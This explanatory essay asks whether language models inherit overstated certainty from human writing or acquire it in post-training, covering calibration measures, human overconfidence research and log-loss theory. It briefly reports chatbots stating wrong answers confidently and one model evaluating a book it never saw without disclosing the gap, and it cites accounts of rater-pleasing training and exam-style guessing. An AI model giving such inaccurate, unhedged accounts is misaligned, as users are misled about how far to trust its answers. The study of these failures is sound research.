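# Do language models inherit overstated certainty from human text?

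## Expressed confidence, calibration and the question of inheritance

Large language models often give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third and placed it at MIT in 2007. Every title and year was wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001, and none of the quoted answers contains "I think" or "probably".

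Chatbots often give wrong answers confidently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer models make fewer factual errors, but their tone has changed less. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes inaccurate answers still written in polished, very confident language. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarizes a test of five chatbots on 250 health questions. The chatbots answered with certainty and few caveats, and refused only two questions.

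Language models may have inherited their overstated certainty from the human text they learn from, since people also claim more certainty than their knowledge supports. Or they may acquire it later, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that score well on tests.

### How developers train a model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of language in that text and can do little except continue a passage. It may continue a question with an answer or with a list of further questions, since web text contains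 both.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model. Developers also use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Any of these steps could change how sure an assistant sounds without changing its knowledge.

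### Reading confidence from a model

The most direct reading is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. For an answer of *n* tokens, researchers usually take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long:

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})\Big)$$

The perplexity of an answer is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Many companies do not release these probabilities. They can also be high for a false sentence if each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

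Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement between repeated samples, without access to its internals. They ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculate the share of answers that match the original one. Four matches out of five give a confidence of 0.8. If the answers are free text, a second model can group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer.

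In a method known as P(True), the researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the token "A". The researcher can also ask for a number directly. The simplest prompt that Xiong and colleagues used tells the model to read the question, answer it and provide its confidence in that answer. Or the researcher can examine the wording the model uses when it answers as it would for any user.

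Token probabilities, agreement between samples and P(True) all derive from the model's internal probabilities. Stated confidence, such as a percentage or the phrase "almost certainly", is text that the model learned to write from examples. The model can write "95%" after an answer to which it gave a token probability of 0.6.

### Certainty in words

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how sure a writer is. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) draws on the linguistics literature to classify the markers that matter for question answering. Hedges weaken a claim, either by making its content less precise ("about", "somewhat") or by lowering the speaker's commitment to it ("I think", "I believe"). Boosters such as "undoubtedly" and "I am certain" strengthen it. Factive verbs such as "know" and "realize" also strengthen a claim, because they presuppose that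 it is true. This is why "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong, while "He believes Madrid is the capital of France" is an ordinary report of a mistake. Evidentials, such as "Wikipedia says" or "I heard", give the source of the information and can strengthen or weaken a claim depending on that source.

Researchers have to turn such phrases into numbers before they can compare them with accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to do this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four chatbots answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from flat assertion to refusal, and drew 10,000 sentences from the results. Five crowd workers rated each sentence from 0 (very uncertain) to 100 (very confident), and were told to judge only its wording and tone, not whether it was true. "I'm positive that the founding year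 of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853" received ratings from 85 to 95. "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height" received 55 to 70, and a sentence with both "If I recall correctly" and "might have been" received 45 to 65. A statement about a meeting in South Carolina, with no marker of confidence or doubt, received 70 to 85. So readers take an unhedged statement as fairly confident, and a model can sound sure without boosters such as "I'm positive."

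Tao and colleagues then trained a small language model on human ratings to predict the score of any new sentence. Its mean squared error was about 51, or a typical error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 13.5 points for GPT-5 on the same task. These figures overstate how much readers agree, because the team discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level before computing the averages, leaving only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. Only 64 of the 1,622 sentences in the final test set come from the high-confidence level, which matters most for overconfidence. Ulmer and colleagues also cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A calibration figure for words therefore depends partly on whose interpretations it uses.

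### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of language models with missing clinical information, also describes overconfidence as a systematic tendency to attach high confidence to wrong answers. Establishing such a tendency takes many answers. A single confident error, such as a wrong dissertation title, is not enough, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95% confidence.

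Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 70% confidence, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 68%, so it is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight the gaps by the share of answers in the bin:

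$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| = 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.17$$

Here the ECE equals the overconfidence because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident model can also have a high ECE.

The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, each right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.9025, while at 70% they add 0.09 and 0.49. The total over the 100 answers is 25.55, for a Brier score of about 0.256. Lower scores are better. The expected score is lowest when the model states the true probability, which makes the Brier score a "proper scoring rule".

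Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones form 2,176 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 588 pairs and ties in 1,120, so the AUROC is (588 + 560) / 2,176, or about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for assigning confidence at random.

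If the same model attaches 68% confidence to every answer, its ECE falls to zero and its Brier score improves to about 0.218. But its AUROC is exactly 0.5, so the stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Xiong and colleagues found nearly this case in practice. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and stated 100% confidence on all of them. The ECE was only 0.064, but the stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

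The results for a given model also depend on how its confidence is read. Tao and colleagues compared six readings on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table gives their results for two openly available assistants. "Words, with instruction" means that the prompt included an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

| Reading | gpt-oss-120b: ECE | gpt-oss-120b: AUROC | Qwen3-235B: ECE | Qwen3-235B: AUROC |
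|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, by default | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Words, with instruction | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Stated percentage | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

By default, the wording of either model's answer gives almost no indication of whether the answer is right, although agreement between samples is a fairly good indicator. The models' ordinary prose therefore leaves out available information about how likely they are to be right. When the prompt asked for hedges, Claude Sonnet 4's ECE on the same questions fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82, while GPT-5's scores hardly changed. This makes it hard to attribute overconfident prose to ignorance alone, since at least some of these models can express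 doubt but do not do so by default.

### The inheritance claim and its rival

The idea that models take this default from people appears in two papers from 2023. Zhou and colleagues ended trivia prompts with one of 50 markers, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and found that GPT-3 answered more accurately after weakening phrases (47% on average) than after strengthening ones (40%). They suggested that models may be mimicking observed language use instead of reflecting real uncertainty. But the researchers supplied the markers, so the experiment shows how models respond to certainty words and gives little evidence of how sure models sound when no marker is supplied.

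Xiong and colleagues asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to state their confidence as percentages. Most of the answers fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Accuracy was much lower. The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3 over eight sets of questions. The pattern resembled what Zhou and colleagues had reported from training text, and Xiong and colleagues conjectured that models "might be imitating human expressions when verbalizing confidence".

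The multiples of 5 fit this conjecture well, since people round this way and it is hard to see why a reward for good answers would favour 85 over 83. The high values are much weaker evidence, because a run of 95s could come either from copying people or from training with raters who like assured answers. Xiong and colleagues did not test between these explanations and offered imitation only as a possibility.

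"Inheritance" can mean several things. One is that models copy how often people express certainty or doubt. For example, a model trained on encyclopedia articles with few hedges would also hedge little when it answers in that style. Researchers can test this by counting hedges, but a match in frequency does not show that the model hedges the right statements. A model that hedged a random tenth of its sentences would hedge as often as a careful writer who hedged only the doubtful tenth.

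A stronger claim is that models copy people's mismatch between certainty and truth. People overstate their certainty on many tasks. If the claims that writers call "certain" are true 80% of the time, a good predictor of text would learn to attach "certain" to claims that are true about that often. To test this, researchers need to measure how often human statements are true at each level of expressed certainty, then compare the model's accuracy at the same levels.

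In the remaining version, models could inherit overstated certainty even from people who are not overconfident. A biographer has normally looked up the dates and so has good reason to state them flatly. A model may learn the flat style without learning the dates, and then state a wrong date as flatly as if it had checked. *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case that looks like this. It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the account of a Victorian headmaster's cricket in a 1977 biography, which was printed in 2,000 copies and apparently never digitized. The model called the biographer's assessment "slightly generous" and explained the biographer's motives. It had no access to the book and did not mention this at any of the reasoning settings tried. When the prompt also asked for epistemic humility, the model admitted the gap at only one setting and mostly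 just softened its adjectives at the others.

Reviewers write this way, and nearly all of them have read the book. Still, the case does not show where the tone came from. As the post points out, the model may be unable to detect gaps in its knowledge, or its training may have led it to hide them.

The second possibility is part of the rival explanation, that post-training creates the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues compare models with students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank. A guess can only help, so tuning a model to such tests tends to produce one that guesses. Human raters may also contribute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an "alignment account" of false statements, in which RLHF optimizes for whatever raters reward, and raters prefer responses that agree with them. However, Kalai and colleagues note that post-training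 also reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

If overconfidence comes from human text, a base model should already show it, its strength should vary with the habits of writers in different fields and languages, and changing the pretraining text should change it. If it comes from post-training, the gap between confidence and accuracy should appear or widen during post-training, and changing the reward should change that gap even if the pretraining text stays the same. Base models tend to be better calibrated than the assistants built from them, which favours the post-training explanation, at least for token probabilities.

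Pretraining and preference training may both contribute, and Ulmer and colleagues name both training data and alignment as sources of bias. Models could learn a range of tones in pretraining, from diffident to certain, and preference training could then favor the more certain ones. If raters like confident answers, that selection would also be partly human in origin, but it would reflect readers' preferences rather than writers' habits.

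Any test between these accounts has to measure confidence the same way in each model. If a study compared a base model's token probabilities with an assistant's written percentages, the models would differ in both training stage and measure, and either difference could cause a gap between the results.

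## How well people's statements of certainty match the truth

Models can copy overstated certainty from people only if people overstate their certainty in the text that models learn from. Psychologists have measured people's calibration for decades and found overconfidence on many tasks. But the degree of overconfidence depends heavily on the questions, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where people have to answer even when they don't know.

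### Calibration experiments

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early research and added new experiments. In the usual design, participants choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then state the probability that they chose correctly. This should be at least 50%, since a random guess would be right half the time. Researchers then compare the stated probabilities with accuracy, much as they now do for language models.

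In one study, 40 armed forces personnel answered 50 questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They were substantially overconfident. So were staff at a research institute who answered the same questions, and British undergraduates who answered different ones.

Some tasks gave participants almost no useful information. They were right 53% of the time when judging whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, and 47% of the time when predicting from charts whether stocks would rise or fall over three weeks. In both tasks, participants were no more accurate when they stated higher probabilities.

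Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated in their own field than on general knowledge. They answered 50 questions on each and got 76% right on both.

Across 16 of these experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Participants became more confident as the questions became easier (the correlation was 0.91), but not by enough. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

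In a second design, participants estimate quantities by giving a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value. If their certainty were accurate, only 2% of true values would fall outside the ranges. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% fell outside.

Weather forecasters, however, were well calibrated, and they typically had several years' experience of giving probabilities. A group of 150 Israeli students with no special training in probability or foreign affairs also came remarkably close to good calibration when they estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao.

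People mostly ask chatbots open questions, such as "What is absinthe?" The classic figures for human overconfidence come from a different task, and by 1976 only one researcher had measured people's calibration on open questions.

### Overestimation and overprecision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated several things that researchers had called by one name. Overestimation means thinking that you did better than you did, like a student who expects five right answers on a quiz and has three. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate, whether the belief is flattering or not. A student who is 90% sure of having failed, and is wrong far more often than one time in ten, is overprecise without overestimating anything. (Their third kind, overplacement, is an inflated view of one's rank among other people.)

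Confidence in single answers can't separate overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) from overprecision (being too sure your beliefs are accurate), because someone who is too sure that an answer is right is doing both. Moore and Healy therefore asked about whole quizzes. Their 82 participants each took 18 quizzes of ten trivia questions. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10. Part of their pay depended on a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities.

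| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate after the quiz | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

Moore and Healy explain this pattern without assuming that people flatter themselves. Before a quiz, participants expected to score 5.36 on average. Afterwards they had an impression of how it went, but an unreliable one, so a sensible estimate lies between the two:

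$$\text{estimate} = \alpha \times \text{prior expectation} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{impression}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The prior expectation pulls the estimate up on a hard quiz, where it is too high, and down on an easy quiz, where it is too low. The averages in the table correspond to an α of about 0.17 for hard quizzes and 0.06 for easy ones. This fits Moore and Healy's suggestion that people can tell more reliably whether they got a question right when it is easy than when it is hard.

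Overprecision was more persistent. For each prediction, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which the participant had assigned as close to 90% probability as possible. Participants assigned these ranges 90.5% probability on average, but the actual score fell within them only 73.1% of the time. This rate was 55.1% before the quiz, when participants knew least, and 85.6% just after it. Confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy's theory does not explain why.

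This makes overprecision a better candidate than overestimation for a general human habit that models could learn. But the evidence for it comes mainly from numerical ranges, and people seldom write ranges such as "between 3 and 5, with 90% confidence".

### How much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact

Some of the hard-easy effect would appear even if people had no bias. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes three statistical causes.

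The limits of the confidence scale can make people look overconfident or underconfident. When people choose between two answers, their confidence in their choice can't go below 50% or above 100%. In the experiment where participants were right 43% of the time, they therefore had to appear at least 7 points overconfident. If they had been right every time, they could only have been underconfident or exactly calibrated. Mistakes in reporting confidence have a similar effect, since someone who feels 100% sure can only report a number that is too low, and someone who feels 50% sure can only report one that is too high.

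People can also appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because researchers compute overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, and then compare it with accuracy. Suppose someone is perfectly calibrated: they are 75% confident on four sets of questions and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. By luck, they get 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% right. The two "easy" sets now show underconfidence of 5 points and the two "hard" sets show overconfidence of 5 points, so the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1.

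The last is regression to the mean. Confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated, so sets of questions with unusually low accuracy tend to have confidence closer to the average. This can even make the same kind of judgement look biased in opposite directions. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev et al. (1994) noted that people look too cautious in one line of research and too sure in another, and traced both results to random error in judgement.

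When Juslin and colleagues reviewed the studies with two-option questions and corrected for the first two causes, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. They also found that, difficulty aside, people are less overconfident on a representative sample of questions, such as questions about pairs of countries drawn at random, than on questions an experimenter has picked. Experimenters may pick questions that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

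Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned part of this argument into a proof. Let *d* be the share of right answers on a test and *f* the average confidence. Overconfidence is *f* − *d*, and its covariance with accuracy is

$$\text{cov}(d, f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d)$$

This is negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, and a negative value means there is a hard-easy effect. Accuracy nearly always varies more, because each answer is either right or wrong and luck affects the total. Merkle concludes that all kinds of judges, including perfectly calibrated ones, will show the effect in almost any realistic experiment.

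The critique has limits. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave two new groups a hard test and an easy test, with questions drawn from an earlier test, and found the same pattern. Luck in the first participants' answers can't explain the repeated pattern, although misleading questions and the limits of the confidence scale still could. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains even with better-chosen questions, and objected that "overconfidence" in the regression account means something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

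People do seem to be overconfident on hard questions, but the size of the gap between their confidence and their accuracy depends a lot on the test. A language model could also show a hard-easy effect for purely statistical reasons, so finding one is weak evidence that the model learned it from people.

### What hedges and round numbers convey

In the experiments, participants state a probability because a researcher asks for one. In ordinary language, people choose their own words and often have aims other than reporting how sure they are.

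One difficulty is that people use "possible" for anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. Ulmer and colleagues also describe research in which listeners took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. The listeners apparently thought the speaker might be softening bad news.

People hedge more with a manager, teacher or parent than with an equal, and more when the consequences are serious. Hedging also protects their credibility, because a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses more of it than a cautious one. They can use boosters to persuade. An employee who writes "I think the figure might be wrong" to a manager may be quite certain that it is. Someone who counted that sentence as doubt would judge the employee underconfident.

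People usually round percentages to multiples of 5 or 10, so these figures are less exact than they look. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers also use round numbers to signal that they don't know the exact value. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes a probability by at most 2.5 points, so it can't account for the 17-point gap between confidence and accuracy in Moore and Healy's ranges. Rounding matters more at the top of the scale, where changing 98% to 100% removes the remaining doubt. In a fifth of the estimates in Moore and Healy's experiment, participants put all their probability on a single score.

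### Hedging and overstatement in research writing

Research articles are useful for studying overstated certainty because authors are expected to match their wording to their evidence. The linguist Ken Hyland described how they do this with hedges and boosters. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, draws on Hyland's work to distinguish how well evidence supports a claim from how strongly the author words it. Authors risk rejection if they word a claim too strongly and may fail to persuade if they word it too weakly.

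Yao and colleagues (2023), cited by Thelwall, counted hedging words in 2,652 articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021 and found that hedges became rarer. They linked the decline to a more promotional style of science writing. Fewer hedges may mean more overstatement, but the evidence could also have become stronger.

Counting hedges is a crude way to measure certainty. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings from news stories and abstracts sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated at only 0.55 with the ratings, so it accounted for about 30% of their variation. For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contained none of the hedges counted. The kind of hedge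 also mattered. Doubt about whether an effect exists made a finding sound much less certain, while an approximate number ("about 250 people") hardly did.

The same finding can also appear with different degrees of certainty in different places. Pei and Jurgens trained a model on their ratings and applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared in both abstracts and news stories. The news versions sounded less certain on average, contrary to the common complaint that journalists exaggerate science. Thelwall used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles in eight journals stated its main result. In six of the journals, the discussion sections stated the result less strongly than the abstracts or conclusions did.

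Many articles are behind paywalls but their abstracts are free, so a model may learn more from abstracts, which sound assured, than from the more cautious discussion sections. Thelwall raised this risk but did not test whether it makes models more confident.

These studies measure how certain authors sound but don't check whether that certainty is justified. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, come closer by comparing claims with the evidence in the same paper. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models searched the rest of each paper for evidence and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the peer reviewers' comments. Including the comments raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

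Two researchers checked the scores for a sample of only 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method also can't show whether a claim is true, because a modest claim may rest on a faulty experiment and an overstated one may turn out to be right. If language models tend to accept confident prose, their scores could miss the kind of overstatement that matters most here.

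### Machine-learning abstracts since ChatGPT

Language models may have started to change the record of human writing. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared 16,754 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with 28,192 from after it. In the abstracts, hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive verbs such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove" barely changed, going from 9.29 to 9.25. Since these abstracts have about 177 words each, the average fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

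Hedging also fell within each of the two conferences that spanned both periods, so the addition of new conferences to the collection does not fully explain the drop. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms should also have raised assertive language. They think a loss of hedges alone fits the idea that AI tools remove cautious wording when they draft or polish text.

The inference is plausible but far from certain. Authors could drop hedges without adding boosters. Yao and colleagues found that hedges were already declining in *Science* well before ChatGPT. Jang and colleagues did not identify which abstracts had AI help, so they could not check whether hedges declined more in those abstracts than in the others.

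AI editing alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the fall. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose that share held for the whole later period and the other abstracts kept their old rate of 1.88. Even if the modified abstracts had contained no hedges, the average would have fallen only to 1.46, about the level Jang and colleagues found. Either AI use was much more common at these conferences than the estimate suggests, or something else also reduced hedging.

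If model-written prose feeds back into published text, researchers will find it harder to test whether models inherit overstated certainty from human writing. A recent corpus might match a model's level of hedging because earlier models influenced the corpus. Text from before late 2022 mostly avoids this problem.

### From laboratory answers to written text

The most direct evidence of what models could inherit would come from a study that checked everyday statements in forums, news reports or commentary against the truth. Weather forecasters are the closest example among the groups described here, since they attach probabilities to real forecasts and can then check how often they were right. They are well calibrated, so people are not overconfident in every kind of statement. But few writers get such quick and regular feedback, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the forecasters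 were well calibrated because of their training, their experience or the kind of quantity they predict.

Laboratory results are a poor substitute for a study of published text. They show that people can be too certain of their beliefs, especially on hard questions, and some of that overconfidence must appear in their writing. But experimenters often reward people for giving honest probabilities, while writers may gain from sounding surer than they are. If so, published text would be more overconfident than laboratory answers.

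Selection works in the other direction, because people who don't know an answer seldom write one. Suppose an experiment requires 100 people to say what year a local bridge opened and how sure they are. If only 20 know, many of the answers will be wrong. Online, the other 80 mostly post nothing. If 19 people who know the year and one who guesses wrong each state it as plain fact, 95% of the posts are right and their certainty is largely justified. A model trained on these posts learns from 20 confident statements and almost nothing written by the people who didn't know.

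## What learning to predict human text should carry over, in theory

In pretraining, a model does well by giving high probability to the text that people wrote. This pushes its internal probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. It also teaches the model to write "certainly" where a human writer would have, whether or not the model's own answer is right.

### Why prediction favours calibrated probabilities

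Developers train a base model to minimize its log loss. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

Suppose that 75% of writers continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 25% with "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" probability *p* and "Sydney" the rest has an expected loss of

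$$L(p) = -0.75\log p - 0.25\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = -\frac{0.75}{p} + \frac{0.25}{1-p}$$

The derivative is zero only at *p* = 0.75, where the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.562. The loss is 0.693 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.787 at *p* = 0.95, so in this case being this overconfident gives a higher loss than having no preference.

The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If *q* is the distribution of the text and *p* the model's, then

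$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's, and is zero only when they are equal. This makes log loss a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that if a model predicts every next token with the right probability, it also gives the right probability to the whole sequence.

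Real models never reach this minimum, but they can be calibrated in a basic sense without coming close to it. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of all the strings that a model considers likely by the same factor, then rescaling so the total is still 1. If the model gave those strings too much or too little probability overall, some factor would reduce the loss. Training should therefore remove the error, provided the model can represent such a simple change. A model that gave every string the same probability would also be calibrated in this sense, despite knowing nothing about language.

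However, the probabilities match how often people write a claim, not how likely it is to be true. If a quarter of writers write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the best predictor will still give "Sydney" a 25% probability no matter how long training lasts.

### Two ways to sound too sure

As with any other token, the best predictor gives "certainly" a probability equal to the share of writers who would use it at that point. The loss does not depend on whether the claim is true. Likewise, if half of writers follow an answer with "90% sure" and half with "60% sure", the best predictor produces each half the time, even if the answer is right only a third of the time.

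Suppose writers are right 75% of the time when they say "certainly", and a model has the same knowledge. The model learns to use the word where they do, so its "certainly" statements are also true 75% of the time. If readers take the word to mean 95%, the writers and the model are both overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The model's token probabilities may also be overconfident, depending on how widely writers share misconceptions. If three in four writers are right on each question, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 75%, which matches how often it would be right if it sampled its answers. (If it always chose its most likely answer, it would be right every time.) But if writers all agree on each question and are all wrong on a quarter of them, the model gives their answers probabilities of nearly 100%, although only 75% of those answers are true.

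In the second example, the writers are right 95% of the time when they say "certainly", so readers who take the word to mean 95% are correct. The model has learned only 60% of the answers. For the other questions, it has learned only what kind of answer to give, such as a year or a surname, and nearly all its guesses are wrong. It has also learned that writers on this subject say "certainly", so it uses the word every time. This makes it overconfident by about 35 percentage points, although the people it learned from were well calibrated. When it doesn't know a year, it may give dozens of possible years a low probability each and still give "certainly" a high one.

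The two effects add up:

$$\text{overconfidence in words} = (\text{confidence readers hear} - \text{writers' accuracy}) + (\text{writers' accuracy} - \text{model's accuracy})$$

This gives 20 + 0 in the first example and 0 + 35 in the second. Only the first term is human overconfidence. The second term comes from the model copying the tone of people who know more than it does.

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the second argument about imitation in general. Suppose a person acts on some fact *h* that the model can't see. The model's best prediction of the person's action *x* averages over the possibilities:

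$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing *h* and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The model will also ask questions or look things up only as often as the person did, which is too rarely if it knows less than the person. If it knows more, it will collect information it does not need. In the post's example, the model copies a person doing mental arithmetic, and it uses a calculator too rarely if it is worse at arithmetic than the person and too often if it is better.

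### No lesson from the model's own mistakes

Pretraining gives the model little chance to correct this. The training text doesn't label statements as true or false, as Kalai and colleagues note, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. It also learns only to continue what people wrote. When it gives a low probability to the year in a biography, training raises the probability of that year. The training text never includes the model's own wrong year followed by "but I'm not sure about that".

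Hedges in the text show where the *writers* were unsure. A model can learn from them that people hedge about next year's election or the causes of the Bronze Age collapse. It gets no such signal about a minor poet's birthplace, because everyone who wrote about the poet had looked it up.

### Markers before and after the answer

A model writes from left to right, so it matters whether the confidence marker comes before or after the answer. Suppose 80 of 100 writers say they are certain, and 60 of those 80 are right. The other 20 say "I think", and 10 of them are right.

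If the marker comes first, as in "It was certainly 1931", the model has to choose it from the question alone. A perfect predictor of these writers would express certainty 80% of the time and be right in 75% of those cases. If the marker comes last, as in "1931, I'm certain", the model can use the answer too. Of the 70 right answers, 60 came from writers who expressed certainty, so the model would express certainty after 86% of its right answers. It would also do so after 67% of its wrong answers (20 out of 30). In the long run, both orders produce the same combinations of marker and answer in the same proportions.

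Whether the certainty marker comes before or after the answer matters when a model knows less than the writers it learned from. If the marker comes first, the model states the writers' usual certainty and then has to produce an answer it may not have. If the marker comes last, the model has already written a guess, but it continues in the tone of the writers in its training text, who all had some reason for the answers they gave. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark that a model is unlikely to add "actually never mind, I have no idea", because its training text has no such retractions.

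A marker after the answer could still be more accurate, because the model could use its uncertainty about the answer it has just written. Pretraining encourages this only to the extent that writers hedge on the same questions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured models' confidence before and after they answered. Hallucinated answers had the highest confidence at both points, falling only slightly from 0.837 before to 0.758 after, while answers that failed through faulty reasoning had the lowest. The models included assistants such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so post-training may also have shaped these figures.

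### Calibration over meanings

A model can word the same answer to an open-ended question in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on tokens also calibrates a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers.

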